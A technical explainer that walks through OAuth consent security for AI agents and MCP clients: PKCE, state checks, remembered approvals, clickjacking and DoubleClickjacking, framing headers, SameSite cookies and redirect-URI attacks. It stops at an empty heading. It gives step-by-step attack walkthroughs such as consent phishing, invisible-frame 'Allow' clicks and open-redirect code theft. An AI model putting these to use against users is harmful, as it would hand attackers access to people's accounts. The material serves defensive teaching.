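# Securing OAuth consent for AI agents: per-client consent, redirect address checks and protection against framing

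## How a person gives an AI agent access to an account

OAuth is an open standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account at another service without handing over the password. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published version 2.0 in October 2012. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, gathers later security advice into one document and removes features found to be unsafe. It was still a draft in September 2026, and its working group planned to submit it for approval that December. Most people have encountered OAuth as a page asking whether an application may read their email or files. AI agents now get access to calendars, workspaces and payment services through the same page.

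Before OAuth, an application that wanted someone's data usually asked for their password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in clear text, and could do far more with the account than its job required. The owner could
 shut out one application only by changing the password, which shut out all the others too, and a break-in at any of them exposed the whole account. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that represents a particular permission and expires after a set time. Security then depends on the step where the person approves the token.

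### The four parties

Suppose that Ana wants an AI assistant to read her calendar. Four parties take part.

- The user is Ana, who owns the calendar. The standards call her the resource owner.
- The client is the assistant, the application that asks for access on her behalf. It may run on a company's server, on her laptop or on her phone.
- The authorisation server signs Ana in, asks whether she approves, and issues codes and tokens.
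- The protected service holds the calendar and answers requests that carry a valid token. The standards call it the resource server, and the same company often runs both servers.

During the approval, the client and the authorisation server communicate only through Ana's browser. Each sends the browser to the other with a message in the web address, but neither can detect what caused the browser to arrive. Much of what follows covers ways to fix this problem.

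### One request, step by step

Ana presses "Connect calendar" in the assistant, and the assistant sends her browser to the authorisation server with a request like this one (the names and values are illustrative, and the line breaks are for reading):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=assistant-417
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &scope=calendar.read
  &state=k7Qz2mVx
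  &code_challenge=E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTJguCHaoeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM
  &code_challenge_method=S256
Host: login.calendar.example
```

The server signs Ana in and shows the consent screen, which gives the assistant's name and the access it wants. She approves. The server sends her browser back to the assistant:

```
HTTP/1.1 302 Found
Location: https://assistant.example/callback
  ?code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA
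  &state=k7Qz2mVx
  &iss=https%3A%2F%2Flogin.calendar.example
```

The `code` is the authorisation code. It works once and not for long (the OAuth 2.1 draft recommends ten minutes at most), and the calendar itself will not accept it. The assistant has to exchange it for a token, and for this it contacts the authorisation server directly, without the browser:

```
POST /token
Host: login.calendar.example

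grant_type=authorization_code
  &code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA
  &client_id=assistant-417
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example%2Fcallback
  &code_verifier=dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk
```

```
{ "access_token": "2YotnFZFEjr1zCsicMWpAA",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "calendar.read" }
```

From then on the assistant attaches the token to each request it makes to the calendar. "Bearer" means that the calendar will serve whoever presents the token. The return address therefore carries a code instead of the token, because web addresses leak into browser histories and server logs. A leaked code does less harm, since the server can require something more from whoever tries to redeem it. An older variant, the implicit grant, put the token itself in the return address. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues,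 2025) advises against it, and OAuth 2.1 drops it.

### What the name, the address and the scope protect

The server uses the `client_id` to choose which application's name to display and which stored settings to apply. Anyone who has seen the `client_id` in one request can copy it into another, so it doesn't prove which application sent the request. An application on its maker's own server, which the standards call a confidential client, can add proof by keeping a secret there and presenting it at the token exchange. An application on Ana's laptop is a public client, as many AI agents are, and can't keep such a secret because every installed copy would contain it and anyone could extract it. Where software can register itself, Hardt and colleagues note that authenticating a client shows only that the same installation has come back, not who wrote it.

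The `redirect_uri` is the address to which the browser will take the code. The server compares it with the addresses on file for that client, and current rules require an exact string match. If none matches, the server must not send the browser there and should show Ana an error instead. This check keeps a legitimate client's codes from going to an attacker's address, but it doesn't stop an attacker who has registered his own client, because his address is on file for that client.

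The `scope` limits what the token can do. With `calendar.read`, the assistant can read appointments but not delete them. The server may grant a narrower scope than the client requested. The scope doesn't restrict what the assistant does with data it has already read. It also doesn't restrict who can use the token, so a thief with a read-only token can read everything the assistant could.

### State and cross-site request forgery

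The `state` value guards against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which an attacker makes a victim's browser send a request that the victim did not intend. The receiving site treats the request as intentional because it comes from a browser where the victim is signed in.

To attack Ana, an attacker named Mallory starts connecting the assistant to his own calendar. He approves the access but stops his browser before it delivers the authorization code to the assistant. He then sends Ana a link to the assistant's callback address with his code in it. If she follows the link while signed in to the assistant, the assistant redeems the code and attaches Mallory's calendar to her account. If the assistant has permission to add entries, it then puts her new appointments in Mallory's calendar, where he can read them.

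With `state`, the assistant stores a random value in Ana's browser session before it sends her away, and accepts an answer only if the same value comes back. Mallory's link carries the value from his own session, or none, so the assistant rejects it. This protection depends on the assistant comparing the values, because the server returns the value unchanged and cannot tell whether anyone checked it. The value must also stay secret, because an attacker who learns it can forge the answer. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe how `state` can leak through the Referer header, which tells a site which page the browser came from. `state` also doesn't help if somebody else gets hold of Ana's own code, which requires a different remedy.

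### What PKCE proves

The remedy is Proof Key for Code Exchange, or PKCE (pronounced "pixy"). It began with phones. Sakimura, Bradley and Agarwal (2015), in *Proof Key for Code Exchange by OAuth Public Clients*, describe a malicious app that registers itself for the same private address scheme as an honest one, so that the phone hands it the honest app's authorisation code. The malicious app already knows the `client_id`, which every copy of the honest app shares, and nothing then stops it from redeeming the code. The attack has a long list of preconditions, but people had seen it in the wild. PKCE adds a secret that exists for one request only:

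1. The client generates a random string of 43 to 128 characters, the code verifier, and keeps it.
2. It computes a hash of the verifier and sends only the hash, as the `code_challenge`. In the standard's notation, code_challenge = BASE64URL-ENCODE(SHA256(ASCII(code_verifier))).
3. The server stores the challenge together with the code that it issues.
4. At the token exchange the client sends the verifier itself. The server hashes it and compares the result with the stored challenge. If they differ, it issues no token.

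A hash is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. The standard recommends 256 bits of randomness in the verifier, which also makes it impractical to guess. An attacker who intercepts the code therefore lacks the verifier that the server requires, even if they also read the original request. An early option called "plain" sent the verifier itself as the challenge, which revealed it to anyone who could read the request. OAuth 2.1 forbids this option.

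PKCE also stops the calendar swap. The server tied Mallory's code to Mallory's challenge, and the assistant, working in Ana's session, doesn't have the matching verifier. Lodderstedt and colleagues therefore let a client rely on PKCE instead of a `state` check if it has made sure the server supports PKCE. With PKCE, the authorisation server does the check and refuses the request before issuing any token.

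But suppose Mallory registers his own client, gives it the same name as Ana's assistant, and sends her a link to the genuine authorisation server. Because he starts the request, he creates the verifier, and the link carries his challenge. Ana signs in, sees a familiar name and approves. The server sends the code to the address on file for this client, which is Mallory's. He presents the code with his verifier, the hash matches, and the server issues him a token for her calendar because every check has passed. PKCE proves that the party redeeming the code is the party that started the request, and Mallory is both. According to oauth.net's page on the standard, *RFC 7636*, PKCE is not client authentication and does not replace it.

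Hardt and colleagues call this consent phishing. They point out that even the best sign-in methods do not prevent it, because Ana really does sign in at the real server. Her only remaining protection is the consent screen and the information it shows about the client.

### Why servers remember an approval

Access tokens expire, in the example above after an hour, and the client then needs a new one. Often it can get one without the user seeing a consent screen, because some servers also issue a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens. Servers decide whether to issue a refresh token based on risk, and they issue one only to some clients. A client without one has to repeat the whole flow, so Ana would face the same consent question every hour.

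So servers record the answer. The next time a request arrives with the same `client_id`, the server finds the earlier approval, in its database or in a cookie in Ana's browser, and sends the browser straight back with a new code. Hardt and colleagues mention such cookies and lasting grants as a way to spare the user repeated consent screens. Showing the screen less often can also help security, because someone who sees it twenty times a day will stop reading it.

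The server looks up the earlier approval by `client_id`, which doesn't prove which application is asking. The OAuth 2.1 draft therefore says the server should not answer repeated requests automatically unless something else assures it that the original client is asking. If an application on the user's own device can't prove its identity, the server should act as though Ana had never approved anything. One acceptable proof is an HTTPS return address that the operating system reserves for that one application. These are "SHOULD" rules, which in the IETF's vocabulary allow exceptions, unlike "MUST" rules.

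Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an attack on a server that carelessly checks the redirect address. The victim normally has to approve the request and might notice something wrong, but if approval is automatic, she only has to open a page for the attack to work.

### How the Model Context Protocol uses OAuth

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is an open protocol for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its three roles. The host is the application the person sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. An MCP client inside the host manages the connection to a server, and one host can run several clients, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026). The MCP server is a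 separate program that offers tools and data, such as a tool that lists the week's appointments.

Some MCP servers run on the user's machine and take their credentials from the local environment. OAuth matters for remote servers, which the client reaches over the web. In that case, the MCP client is the OAuth client and the MCP server is the protected service. The authorisation server may belong to the MCP server's operator or to another company. The first version of the protocol required no authentication for remote servers. The March 2025 revision added OAuth 2.1 and PKCE, and several later revisions have tightened the rules, but authorisation as a whole remains optional.

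In ordinary OAuth, a developer who wants to read calendars registers once with the calendar company and builds its addresses into the application. MCP turns this round. As the maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog, it is the user who picks the service, often by pasting its address into a client whose developer has never heard of it. The client has to find out the rest while running. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) lays out the sequence. The client first sends a request with no token, and the MCP server refuses it with directions:

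```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.calendar.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="calendar.read"
```

The client fetches the document at that address, which lists the authorisation servers that the MCP server accepts. A server may instead leave the address out of its refusal and publish the document at a standard location. The client then fetches the authorisation server's description, which gives the addresses for approval and token exchange. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the client to stop if this description does not list PKCE support.

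The client also needs a client ID, and Model Context Protocol's registration rules offer three ways to get one, here in order of preference:

- With pre-registration, the developer or the user registers the client by hand beforehand and stores the ID in it.
- With a Client ID Metadata Document (CIMD), the client uses as its ID the web address of a file that gives its name and redirect addresses, and the authorisation server fetches the file.
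- With dynamic client registration (DCR), which the July 2026 version of the protocol keeps only for older servers, the client sends its details to the authorisation server and gets a new ID back, often with no check on who is asking.

The flow then runs as it did for Ana, with two additions. First, the client names the MCP server in a `resource` parameter. If the authorisation server supports this parameter, it can issue a token for that MCP server alone, and the MCP server must reject tokens meant for any other recipient. Second, the client compares the `iss` value in the response, if there is one, with the authorisation server it chose. This check matters when a client uses several authorisation servers.

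Nobody knows at the outset everything an agent will try to do, so the Model Context Protocol specification tells clients to begin with the scopes named in the first refusal. If the assistant later tries to add a meeting with its read-only token, the MCP server should answer with a 403 error that names the missing scope. The client then asks for a new token covering both its earlier scopes and the new one, which can bring Ana back to the consent screen. The specification says servers should name everything an operation needs at once, since asking piece by piece would send her through several approvals for a single action. Starting with few scopes limits what early tokens can do, but permissions only grow as scopes are added, so the token at the end of a long task can do everything that any step required.

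### The attacker, and how consent fails

An attacker does not need a special position on the network to attack the approval step. The basic attacker in Lodderstedt and colleagues' model, the "web attacker", can set up websites and servers, register clients at the authorisation server, and get the user to open any address at any time, for example through an advertisement or a plausible email, but cannot read or change messages addressed to others. Zhou and colleagues assume much the same for MCP. Their attacker can send links, host pages and register clients, but cannot break the encryption or take over the user's browser or device. It is sensible to exclude control of the device, because someone who controlled Ana's laptop could press "Allow" themselves.

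Four things can go wrong with consent against an attacker like that:

- The server skips it. It finds an earlier approval on record and issues a code for a request that Ana never saw.
- Ana gives it to the wrong party. She reads the consent screen and approves, but the client behind the name belongs to Mallory.
- Mallory forges it. Ana's browser submits an approval or delivers a code that she did not intend, through CSRF or through clickjacking, where a hidden or disguised page turns a harmless-looking click into a click on "Allow".
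- The server delivers the result to the wrong address. Ana approves the right client, and the code goes to Mallory anyway.

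## Hidden and switched approval pages, 2008 to 2025

In 2008 the web security researchers Robert Hansen and Jeremiah Grossman coined the word "clickjacking" for clicks diverted to a hidden or disguised page. Grossman said in an interview, CGISecurity's *Jeremiah Grossman provides more details on clickjacking attack* (2008), that they had put off a conference talk after Adobe told them one of their examples exploited an unpatched flaw in an Adobe product. He also said they had learned that browser makers had known about the technique since 2002. *Busting Frame Busting* (Rydstedt, Bursztein and colleagues, 2010) traces the technique to a 2002 bug report about transparent frames in Mozilla's browser.

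### An "Allow" button in an invisible frame

A web page can display another page inside itself, in a rectangle known as a frame or iframe. Sites use frames for maps, videos and payment forms. The browser keeps the two pages apart, so a script in the outer page can't read the framed page or press its buttons. The outer page does control the frame's position, size and transparency, though, and Mallory needs nothing more to attack Ana's consent screen:

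1. Mallory registers a client with the calendar company and writes an authorisation request for it. He knows the address of the consent screen because he wrote the request, and he knows where "Allow" appears because he has looked at the screen with his own account.
2. He publishes a page with a "Play" button and loads the consent screen in a frame on the same page.
3. He makes the frame completely transparent and moves it until "Allow" lies exactly over "Play".
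4. Ana opens his page while signed in to her calendar. Her browser attaches her cookies to the frame's request, so the server prepares a consent screen for her account.
5. She clicks "Play". The browser delivers the click to the invisible "Allow" button on top, and the server sends a code to Mallory's address.

*Clickjacking*, a 2012 study by Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, describes an opaque decoy that lets clicks fall through to the page beneath it, and a frame cropped so tightly that only the button shows. An attacker can also cover only part of a page, as in the study's example of a PayPal checkout with a false recipient and amount pasted over the real ones. On a consent screen, the same trick could replace the client's name and the list of permissions while leaving the genuine "Allow" button visible.

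PKCE and the redirect address check don't help here, just as they don't help against consent phishing. The calendar company may also put an unpredictable token in its consent form to prove that a submission came from its own page. That doesn't stop this attack, because the submission does come from that page and includes the right token. Grossman warned in the CGISecurity interview that clickjacking could defeat such tokens.

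It is harder to say how often criminals have done this to OAuth. The clickjacking that had spread widely by 2012 was fairly petty, and mostly used hidden Facebook "Like" and Twitter "Tweet" buttons to advertise the attacker's site. Huang and colleagues cited a published demonstration that hijacked a button on the OAuth approval page, but they called the real-world impact of such demonstrations unclear.

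### Why frame-busting scripts failed

The defence that sites first adopted was a short script on the page they wanted to protect. This is the basic form:

```
if (top.location != location)
  top.location = self.location;
```

`top` is the outermost page in the browser window. If its address differs from that of the page running the script, that page is inside a frame, and the second line sends the whole window to the protected page, where the user can see what she is clicking. Zalewski (2008), who had studied the problem with colleagues at Google, told a web standards mailing list that such scripts were unreliable and did nothing when JavaScript was off.

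Two years later Rydstedt and colleagues surveyed the 500 most visited sites on the Alexa ranking. They found frame busting on 14% of them, and on 60% of the top ten. They could get round every script they found. Their methods fall into a few groups:

- Blocking the escape. When a framed page tries to replace the outer page, the browser notifies the outer page first. Mallory's page can respond with a prompt such as "Do you want to exit PayPal?", which many people would answer with "no". In most browsers of the time it could also cancel the move silently, by requesting an address that returns no content.
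- Switching the script off. The `sandbox` attribute lets a site disable JavaScript in a frame that holds untrusted content. An attacker can apply it to the victim's page, and in Google Chrome, the one browser that then supported it, the user's cookies still reached the frame. Some browsers also had filters against injected scripts, which an attacker could trick into blocking the frame-busting script instead.
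- Adding another frame. Some scripts tried to move the page immediately around them instead of the outermost one. If the attacker nested one frame inside another, every major browser refused the move as a security violation.
- Exploiting exceptions. Some sites let partners frame them and checked the partner's address badly. US Bank's script accepted any domain containing "usbank", which let in the Norwegian bank at husbanken.no.

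Most sites had also left their mobile versions unprotected. Many mobile versions shared a sign-in with the main site, so an attacker could frame the mobile page on a desktop computer and reach the same account.

Most of these scripts showed the page first and then tried to break out of any frame around it. Rydstedt and colleagues proposed keeping the page blank until its script has confirmed that no frame surrounds it, so that if an attacker disables the script, there is nothing to click. They considered this the best script available but not a proven defence. It also leaves the page blank for anyone who browses without JavaScript.

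### Headers that forbid framing

The browser is in a better position to enforce such a rule, since it decides whether to draw the frame at all. Zalewski had suggested a response header for this purpose in September 2008, and Microsoft introduced one, X-Frame-Options, in Internet Explorer 8. Other browsers followed. Ross and Gondrom (2013), in *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options*, documented it for the IETF with three possible values:

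```
X-Frame-Options: DENY
X-Frame-Options: SAMEORIGIN
X-Frame-Options: ALLOW-FROM https://partner.example/
```

A server sends the `X-Frame-Options` header with the page, set to `DENY` or `SAMEORIGIN`. With `DENY`, the browser won't show the page in any frame. `SAMEORIGIN` permits framing by pages with the same scheme, host and port. Browsers in 2013 generally compared the protected page only with the outermost page. If a calendar site embedded an advertisement, the advertisement could frame the calendar's consent screen, and the check would pass because the outermost page belonged to the calendar. Every surrounding frame must now come from the same origin, according to MDN's reference page *X-Frame-Options header*. A consent screen rarely needs to appear in a frame, so `DENY` is the simpler choice.

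The `ALLOW-FROM` value of the `X-Frame-Options` header was meant to let one named partner site frame a page. Modern browsers ignore the whole header when it contains this value, as MDN notes, so any site can frame the page. Browser support was never universal. In the Chromium bug discussion *Chrome not support Allow-From in X-Frame-Options header*, a Chrome developer explained in January 2014 that the team would add new framing controls to a different mechanism, and Mozilla later removed `ALLOW-FROM` from Firefox. Site owners may not notice the change because the header still appears in every response. On the issue tracker for Drupal, a publishing system, the managers of one site describe learning that it was open to clickjacking even though they had set the header, and finding that it loaded in a frame when they tested it.

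The mechanism that Chrome's developers preferred is Content Security Policy (CSP), a header with which a site sets rules for how browsers treat its pages. Its `frame-ancestors` directive lists who may frame a page, and unlike `ALLOW-FROM` it can name several sites:

```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'self'
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'self' https://partner.example
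```

In `frame-ancestors`, `'none'` corresponds to `DENY` in X-Frame-Options, and `'self'` to `SAMEORIGIN`. CentralCSP's *X-Frame-Options vs frame-ancestors, which clickjacking control to use*, a guide from a company that sells CSP tools, points out two common mistakes. The first is relying on `default-src`, which doesn't cover framing. Even a policy that blocks all other content by default lets anyone frame the page unless it includes `frame-ancestors`. The second is putting `frame-ancestors` in a `meta` tag in the page's HTML instead of in the response header. Browsers ignore it in a `meta` tag, and X-Frame-Options has the same restriction.

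If a server sends both headers, `frame-ancestors` prevails. The CSP specification, quoted in WebKit's *Changeset 244589*, requires browsers to ignore X-Frame-Options whenever they are enforcing a policy that contains `frame-ancestors`. Chrome's and Firefox's engines already did this, and the changeset brought WebKit, the engine in Safari, into line after the difference had broken a page on the brokerage site Schwab.com. An administrator therefore can't use `DENY` to make up for a `frame-ancestors` list that is too generous, because browsers will follow the list. A CSP in report-only mode, which logs violations without blocking them, doesn't displace X-Frame-Options. For a consent screen the usual pair is:

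```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'none'
X-Frame-Options: DENY
```

The second line is for old browsers, chiefly Internet Explorer, that never supported the first.

The OAuth standards adopted these measures as they appeared. RFC 6749, the OAuth 2.0 standard of 2012, describes the transparent-frame attack and suggests that authorisation servers use X-Frame-Options, with frame-busting scripts for older browsers. It also advises phone and computer apps to open the approval page in the ordinary browser instead of an embedded browser view. RFC 6819, the 2013 threat model, recommends the same header and fallback. RFC 9700, the 2025 guidance by Lodderstedt and colleagues, requires authorisation servers to prevent clickjacking and recommends using CSP in addition to the older measures. The protection has to cover sign-in and error pages as well as the consent screen, since each header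 applies only to the page it arrives with. MCP's rules for consent pages also forbid framing.

Zalewski had noted in 2008 that a header has a weakness, because every site has to know about it and set it correctly everywhere. Sites were slow to adopt X-Frame-Options. Rydstedt and colleagues found it on three of their 500 sites in 2010. *On the Fragility and Limitations of Current Browser-Provided Clickjacking Protection Schemes* (2012), which covered about two million web pages, found some protection against clickjacking on about 15% of sites.

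### What SameSite cookies change

The attack on Ana worked because her browser sent the calendar's cookies with a request from a frame on Mallory's page. Without them the server wouldn't have recognised her, and the frame would have held a sign-in form. A site can now ask for this behaviour when it sets a cookie:

```
Set-Cookie: session=8fK2...; Secure; HttpOnly; SameSite=Lax
```

With `SameSite=Lax`, the browser doesn't send the cookie when the site is framed on another site, but does send it when the user follows a link that opens the site in the whole window. `Strict` withholds the cookie in both cases, and `None` allows it everywhere. *Severity in Simplicity*, a post by the security company AccessIT Group, describes `Lax` as a browser default that has greatly reduced the risk of clickjacking. Browsers differ in what they assume when the attribute is missing, so it is safer for a server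 to set it explicitly. A company that lets partners embed its signed-in pages must use `None` for the cookies involved, and then only the framing headers protect those pages.

OAuth also limits how strict a server can make the `SameSite` setting on its session cookie. Ana reaches the consent screen from the client's site, so with `Strict` she would appear signed out each time an application asked for access. With `Lax`, she arrives signed in, but this is also true if Mallory's page opens the consent screen in a separate window, where framing headers don't apply.

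### The 2012 experiments

In February 2012, Huang and colleagues tested this possibility on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, offering them 25 cents to follow on-screen instructions for about a minute. They recruited 3,521 people and randomly assigned each to one of 27 groups, which differed in the simulated attack and in the defence, if any. They excluded 370 people who had taken part before and 1,087 assigned to the Facebook groups whose Facebook sign-in could not be confirmed, leaving 2,064. The simulated attacks used harmless copies of the buttons, and the researchers told participants about the deception afterwards.

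One of the attacks went after Google's OAuth dialog, which carried X-Frame-Options. The page asked for a double-click on a decoy button. After the first click it brought up the dialog in a pop-up window, placed so that "Allow Access" was directly under the pointer when the second click came. The headers had no bearing on this, since the dialog was in its own window. The researchers then tried the attack against three ways of making the button wait:

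| Protection on the OAuth window | Participants | Clicked "Allow Access" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 43 (47%) |
| Ignores clicks until visible for 250 milliseconds | 91 | 2 (2%) |
| Ignores clicks until visible for 500 milliseconds | 89 | 1 (1%) |
| Ignores clicks until the pointer enters from outside | 88 | 0 |

The 47% may understate the danger. Of the 46 people who avoided the attack because they ran out of time, 31 had waited more than half a second for the pop-up to appear, longer than most double-clicks last. Huang and colleagues suggested that an attacker could remove the delay by loading the dialog beforehand in a window behind the others. The 47% may also overstate the danger, because the participants were paid to follow instructions on an unfamiliar page, and people browsing for themselves might be less likely to comply.

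A second attack displayed a false mouse pointer some distance from the real one. Participants who thought they were clicking "skip this ad" pressed a button that gave the page access to their webcam. The attack worked on 31 of 72 people (43%). In a control group without the trick, 4 of 68 pressed the same button. Freezing the rest of the screen when the real pointer came within 20 pixels of the dialog reduced the attack's success to 3 of 72.

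The third experiment shows that browser defences against clickjacking can ensure people have time to see a button, but not that they think before clicking it. Participants played a game that rewarded them for clicking buttons as fast as possible, and a Facebook "Like" button appeared among the targets. With a false pointer and careful timing, 83 of 84 people clicked it. But 83 of 84 also clicked it when the researchers simply presented it as the next button, without clickjacking, and 69 of 71 clicked a webcam "allow" button presented the same way. Under the strongest defence, which ignored clicks for a second after the pointer arrived, only 1 of 71 people clicked the first time the pointer entered the button, but 45 of the 71 had clicked it once later clicks were included.

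The researchers wanted browsers to enforce all this. In their design, InContext, a site marks a button as sensitive, and the browser compares the button on screen with how it should look before delivering a click. Their prototype's visual check added about 25 milliseconds to a click on Google's OAuth dialog. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, began a specification based on the idea. In 2014, researchers published five attacks on human perception that bypassed this defense, with success rates between 20% and 99%.

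### DoubleClickjacking

Around the turn of 2025 Paulos Yibelo, a security engineer at Amazon, published a faster version of the double-click attack under the name DoubleClickjacking. In the 2012 attack the consent screen had to load between the two clicks. Yibelo loads it beforehand and uncovers it. Against Ana it would go like this:

1. She presses a button on Mallory's page, which opens a second window in front of the first. The new window asks her to double-click, perhaps to prove that she is human. TechRadar's *Double clicking danger* mentions fake CAPTCHA pages as the lure.
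2. While she reads, a script sends the window behind to the genuine authorisation server, where the consent screen for Mallory's client loads out of sight.
3. She begins the double-click. The front window closes the moment she presses the mouse button for the first time.
4. Her second click lands on "Allow", which has been waiting under the pointer.

DoubleClickjacking opens the consent screen in a full window, so the headers that forbid framing have nothing to block, and the browser sends the session cookie with the request. The Hacker News' *DoubleClickjacking* (2025) quotes Yibelo's claim that the technique bypasses "all known clickjacking protections", including `Lax` and `Strict` cookies. The claim is fair for the protections most sites had deployed, but slightly overstated if "all known" includes the remedies that Huang and colleagues tested. A button that waits for the pointer to enter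 from outside would ignore Ana's second click.

Yibelo's videos showed account takeovers at Salesforce, Slack and Shopify. According to Hurley (2025), he also wrote that the attack "affects almost every website". Three demonstrations can't establish that, but the reasoning is sound for any site where a single click does something serious. OAuth consent screens are natural targets because one click can give an outsider lasting access. The demonstrations don't measure how many people would fall for the trick, and the closest figure is the 47% from 2012, for a version that many participants escaped only because the pop-up was slow.

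### Making the button wait

Yibelo advised site owners to disable important buttons when the page loads and enable them only after the user moves the mouse or presses a key on that page. Ana's second click would then have no effect, because she had done nothing on the consent screen before it. He noted that Dropbox already had something similar. Site owners can add this in a few lines of script without waiting for browser makers.

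Keeping the approval button disabled until the person moves the pointer or presses a key has drawbacks. The page now needs JavaScript, and a fault in the script could leave people unable to approve anything. Touchscreens have no pointer to move, so they need another test. A hand seldom stays perfectly still during a double-click, so a script that accepts the slightest movement could enable the button just in time for the second click. Requiring the pointer to enter the button from outside is safer, and it stopped all 88 attempts in 2012. Huang and colleagues also describe attacks that move the keyboard focus to a hidden page while the victim is typing, so a key press is weaker evidence of intention than it seems.

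A short delay is the obvious alternative, and it would also work on a touchscreen. The timer must start when the consent screen becomes visible, not when it loads, because in Yibelo's attack the screen may have been loaded behind another window for several seconds. The 2012 prototype restarted its timer whenever the window came to the front. Users reportedly found such delays irritating in browsers' own dialogs. Huang and colleagues also imagined a way around them, in which a page pretends to test how steady the user's hand is and asks the user to close their eyes and click after five seconds.

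For the longer term, Yibelo proposed a new response header, similar to X-Frame-Options, that would make browsers block clicks during a rapid switch between windows. Sites wouldn't have to write their own scripts, but browser makers would have to adopt the header, and it would protect only the sites that sent it. Browsers have long used a similar delay to protect some of their own security prompts, such as those for downloads and extensions, but they offer websites less protection. The values that MDN lists as working for X-Frame-Options are still `DENY` and `SAMEORIGIN`, which control only embedding, so an authorisation server has to protect its "Allow" button itself.

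The approval page could also require something that a stray click can't supply, such as the user's password. In 2008, Zalewski considered this acceptable for critical operations but impractical for everyday ones like deleting an email. Approving a new client is closer to a critical operation, at least while it stays rare. An agent that requests its permissions one at a time would trigger the password prompt far more often.

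## Checking the redirect address, 2009 to 2026

The attacks in the previous section trick Ana into approving something by accident. An attacker can also let her knowingly approve an honest client, if he can get the resulting access for himself. OAuth's first serious flaw, made public in April 2009, allowed this kind of attack.

OAuth 1.0 had no authorisation code. The client asked the service for a request token, which identified one attempt to connect, and sent the user to the approval page with that token in the link. Once the user had approved, the client exchanged the same token for lasting access. Nothing tied the person who approved to the person who had started. CGISecurity (2009) quotes the official advisory on the attack, which would have gone like this for Ana:

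1. Mallory starts connecting an honest client to the service but stops when he gets the link to the approval page. He keeps the request token.
2. He persuades Ana to click the link.
3. She sees the real approval page with the honest client's name on it, and approves.
4. Mallory returns to the client with the saved token and completes the connection. The client now shows him Ana's data.

Ana had no way of noticing. The link also contained the callback, the address her browser would return to, and Mallory could change it because the client didn't sign it. This let him keep her browser away from the client, which might otherwise have used up the token in her own session.

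Twitter took its OAuth service offline on 20 April, three days before the advisory appeared, according to the blog post *Guess it's time to wait for OAuth 1.1* (2009). Matt Sanford, a developer at Twitter, later told programmers that the restored service ignored any callback in the link and sent users only to the address on file. Version 1.0a of the protocol fixed the flaw, though LWN's *perl-net-oauth* (2009) shows that one programming library got the fix only in October. In 1.0a, the client sets the callback in advance, in a signed message. After the user approves, the service gives their browser a one-time value that the client must present. Mallory can't finish without that value, which the service sends only through Ana's browser.

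The authorisation code in OAuth 2.0 does the same job as that value. Whoever controls the redirect URI, the address to which the browser returns, gets the code, so the URI is an obvious target.

### What the 2012 standard allowed

OAuth 2.0 dropped the signatures and put the redirect URI back in the link, where anyone can edit it. Protection now depended on the server comparing that URI with the registered addresses. RFC 6749, the 2012 standard, required a plain string comparison if the client had registered a complete address. It recommended complete registration but didn't require it, so a server could record only the scheme, host and path and let the rest vary.

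Matching redirect URIs against patterns let client developers cover many addresses with one pattern, or send each user back to the page they had come from by adding that page to the URI. But Lodderstedt and colleagues report that patterns were harder to implement and manage than exact addresses, and that attackers exploited the resulting mistakes.

Suppose that the maker of Ana's assistant registers `https://*.assistant.example/*`, meaning any page on any of its subdomains. A careless server may read the first `*` as "any characters at all". It will then accept this address, which is on Mallory's site:

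```
https://mallory.example/.assistant.example/
```

A server that reads the pattern correctly still accepts every subdomain. If the maker once ran a help site at an outside hosting company and forgot to delete the DNS record pointing there, Mallory may be able to open an account with that company under the old name and take over the subdomain.

### How a code escapes through a trusted site

Mallory doesn't need a page of his own on the assistant's site if the site has an open redirector. Many sites have one, for instance to warn users before they follow an outside link. Suppose the assistant's redirector is at `/go`, and the authorisation server accepts any address beginning with `https://assistant.example/`.

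Mallory writes an authorisation request with the assistant's client ID and this redirect URI, decoded here for reading:

```
https://assistant.example/go?to=https://mallory.example/
```

He also asks the server to return the code in the fragment, the part of a web address after the `#`, which some servers allow. Ana opens his link, sees the assistant's real name and approves, or the server finds her earlier approval and doesn't ask. The server then sends her browser to the trusted site:

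```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: https://assistant.example/go?to=https://mallory.example/
          #code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA
```

The browser keeps the fragment to itself and requests the rest. The redirector answers with a new destination that has no fragment:

```
HTTP/1.1 303 See Other
Location: https://mallory.example/
```

When a redirect has no fragment of its own, browsers attach the fragment from the previous address. Ana's browser therefore goes to `https://mallory.example/#code=SplxlOBeZQQYbYS6WxSbIA`, where a script on Mallory's page reads the code. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe this attack for the implicit grant, where the attacker gets the access token itself. A code in the query string can also leak if the redirector passes on everything it receives.

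As in consent phishing, PKCE doesn't stop Mallory. If the assistant is a public client, he can redeem Ana's code himself. If it is a confidential client, he lacks its secret, but he can start his own connection at the assistant, copy the challenge from that request into Ana's link, and later hand her code to the assistant in his own browser. The assistant would then supply the secret and the right verifier, and Mallory's account would get access to Ana's calendar. The redirect URI check can still block this second attack, because OAuth 2.0 requires the client to repeat the URI when it redeems the code, and the assistant will send its usual callback instead of the `/go` address that Mallory used.

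### Facebook and Covert Redirect

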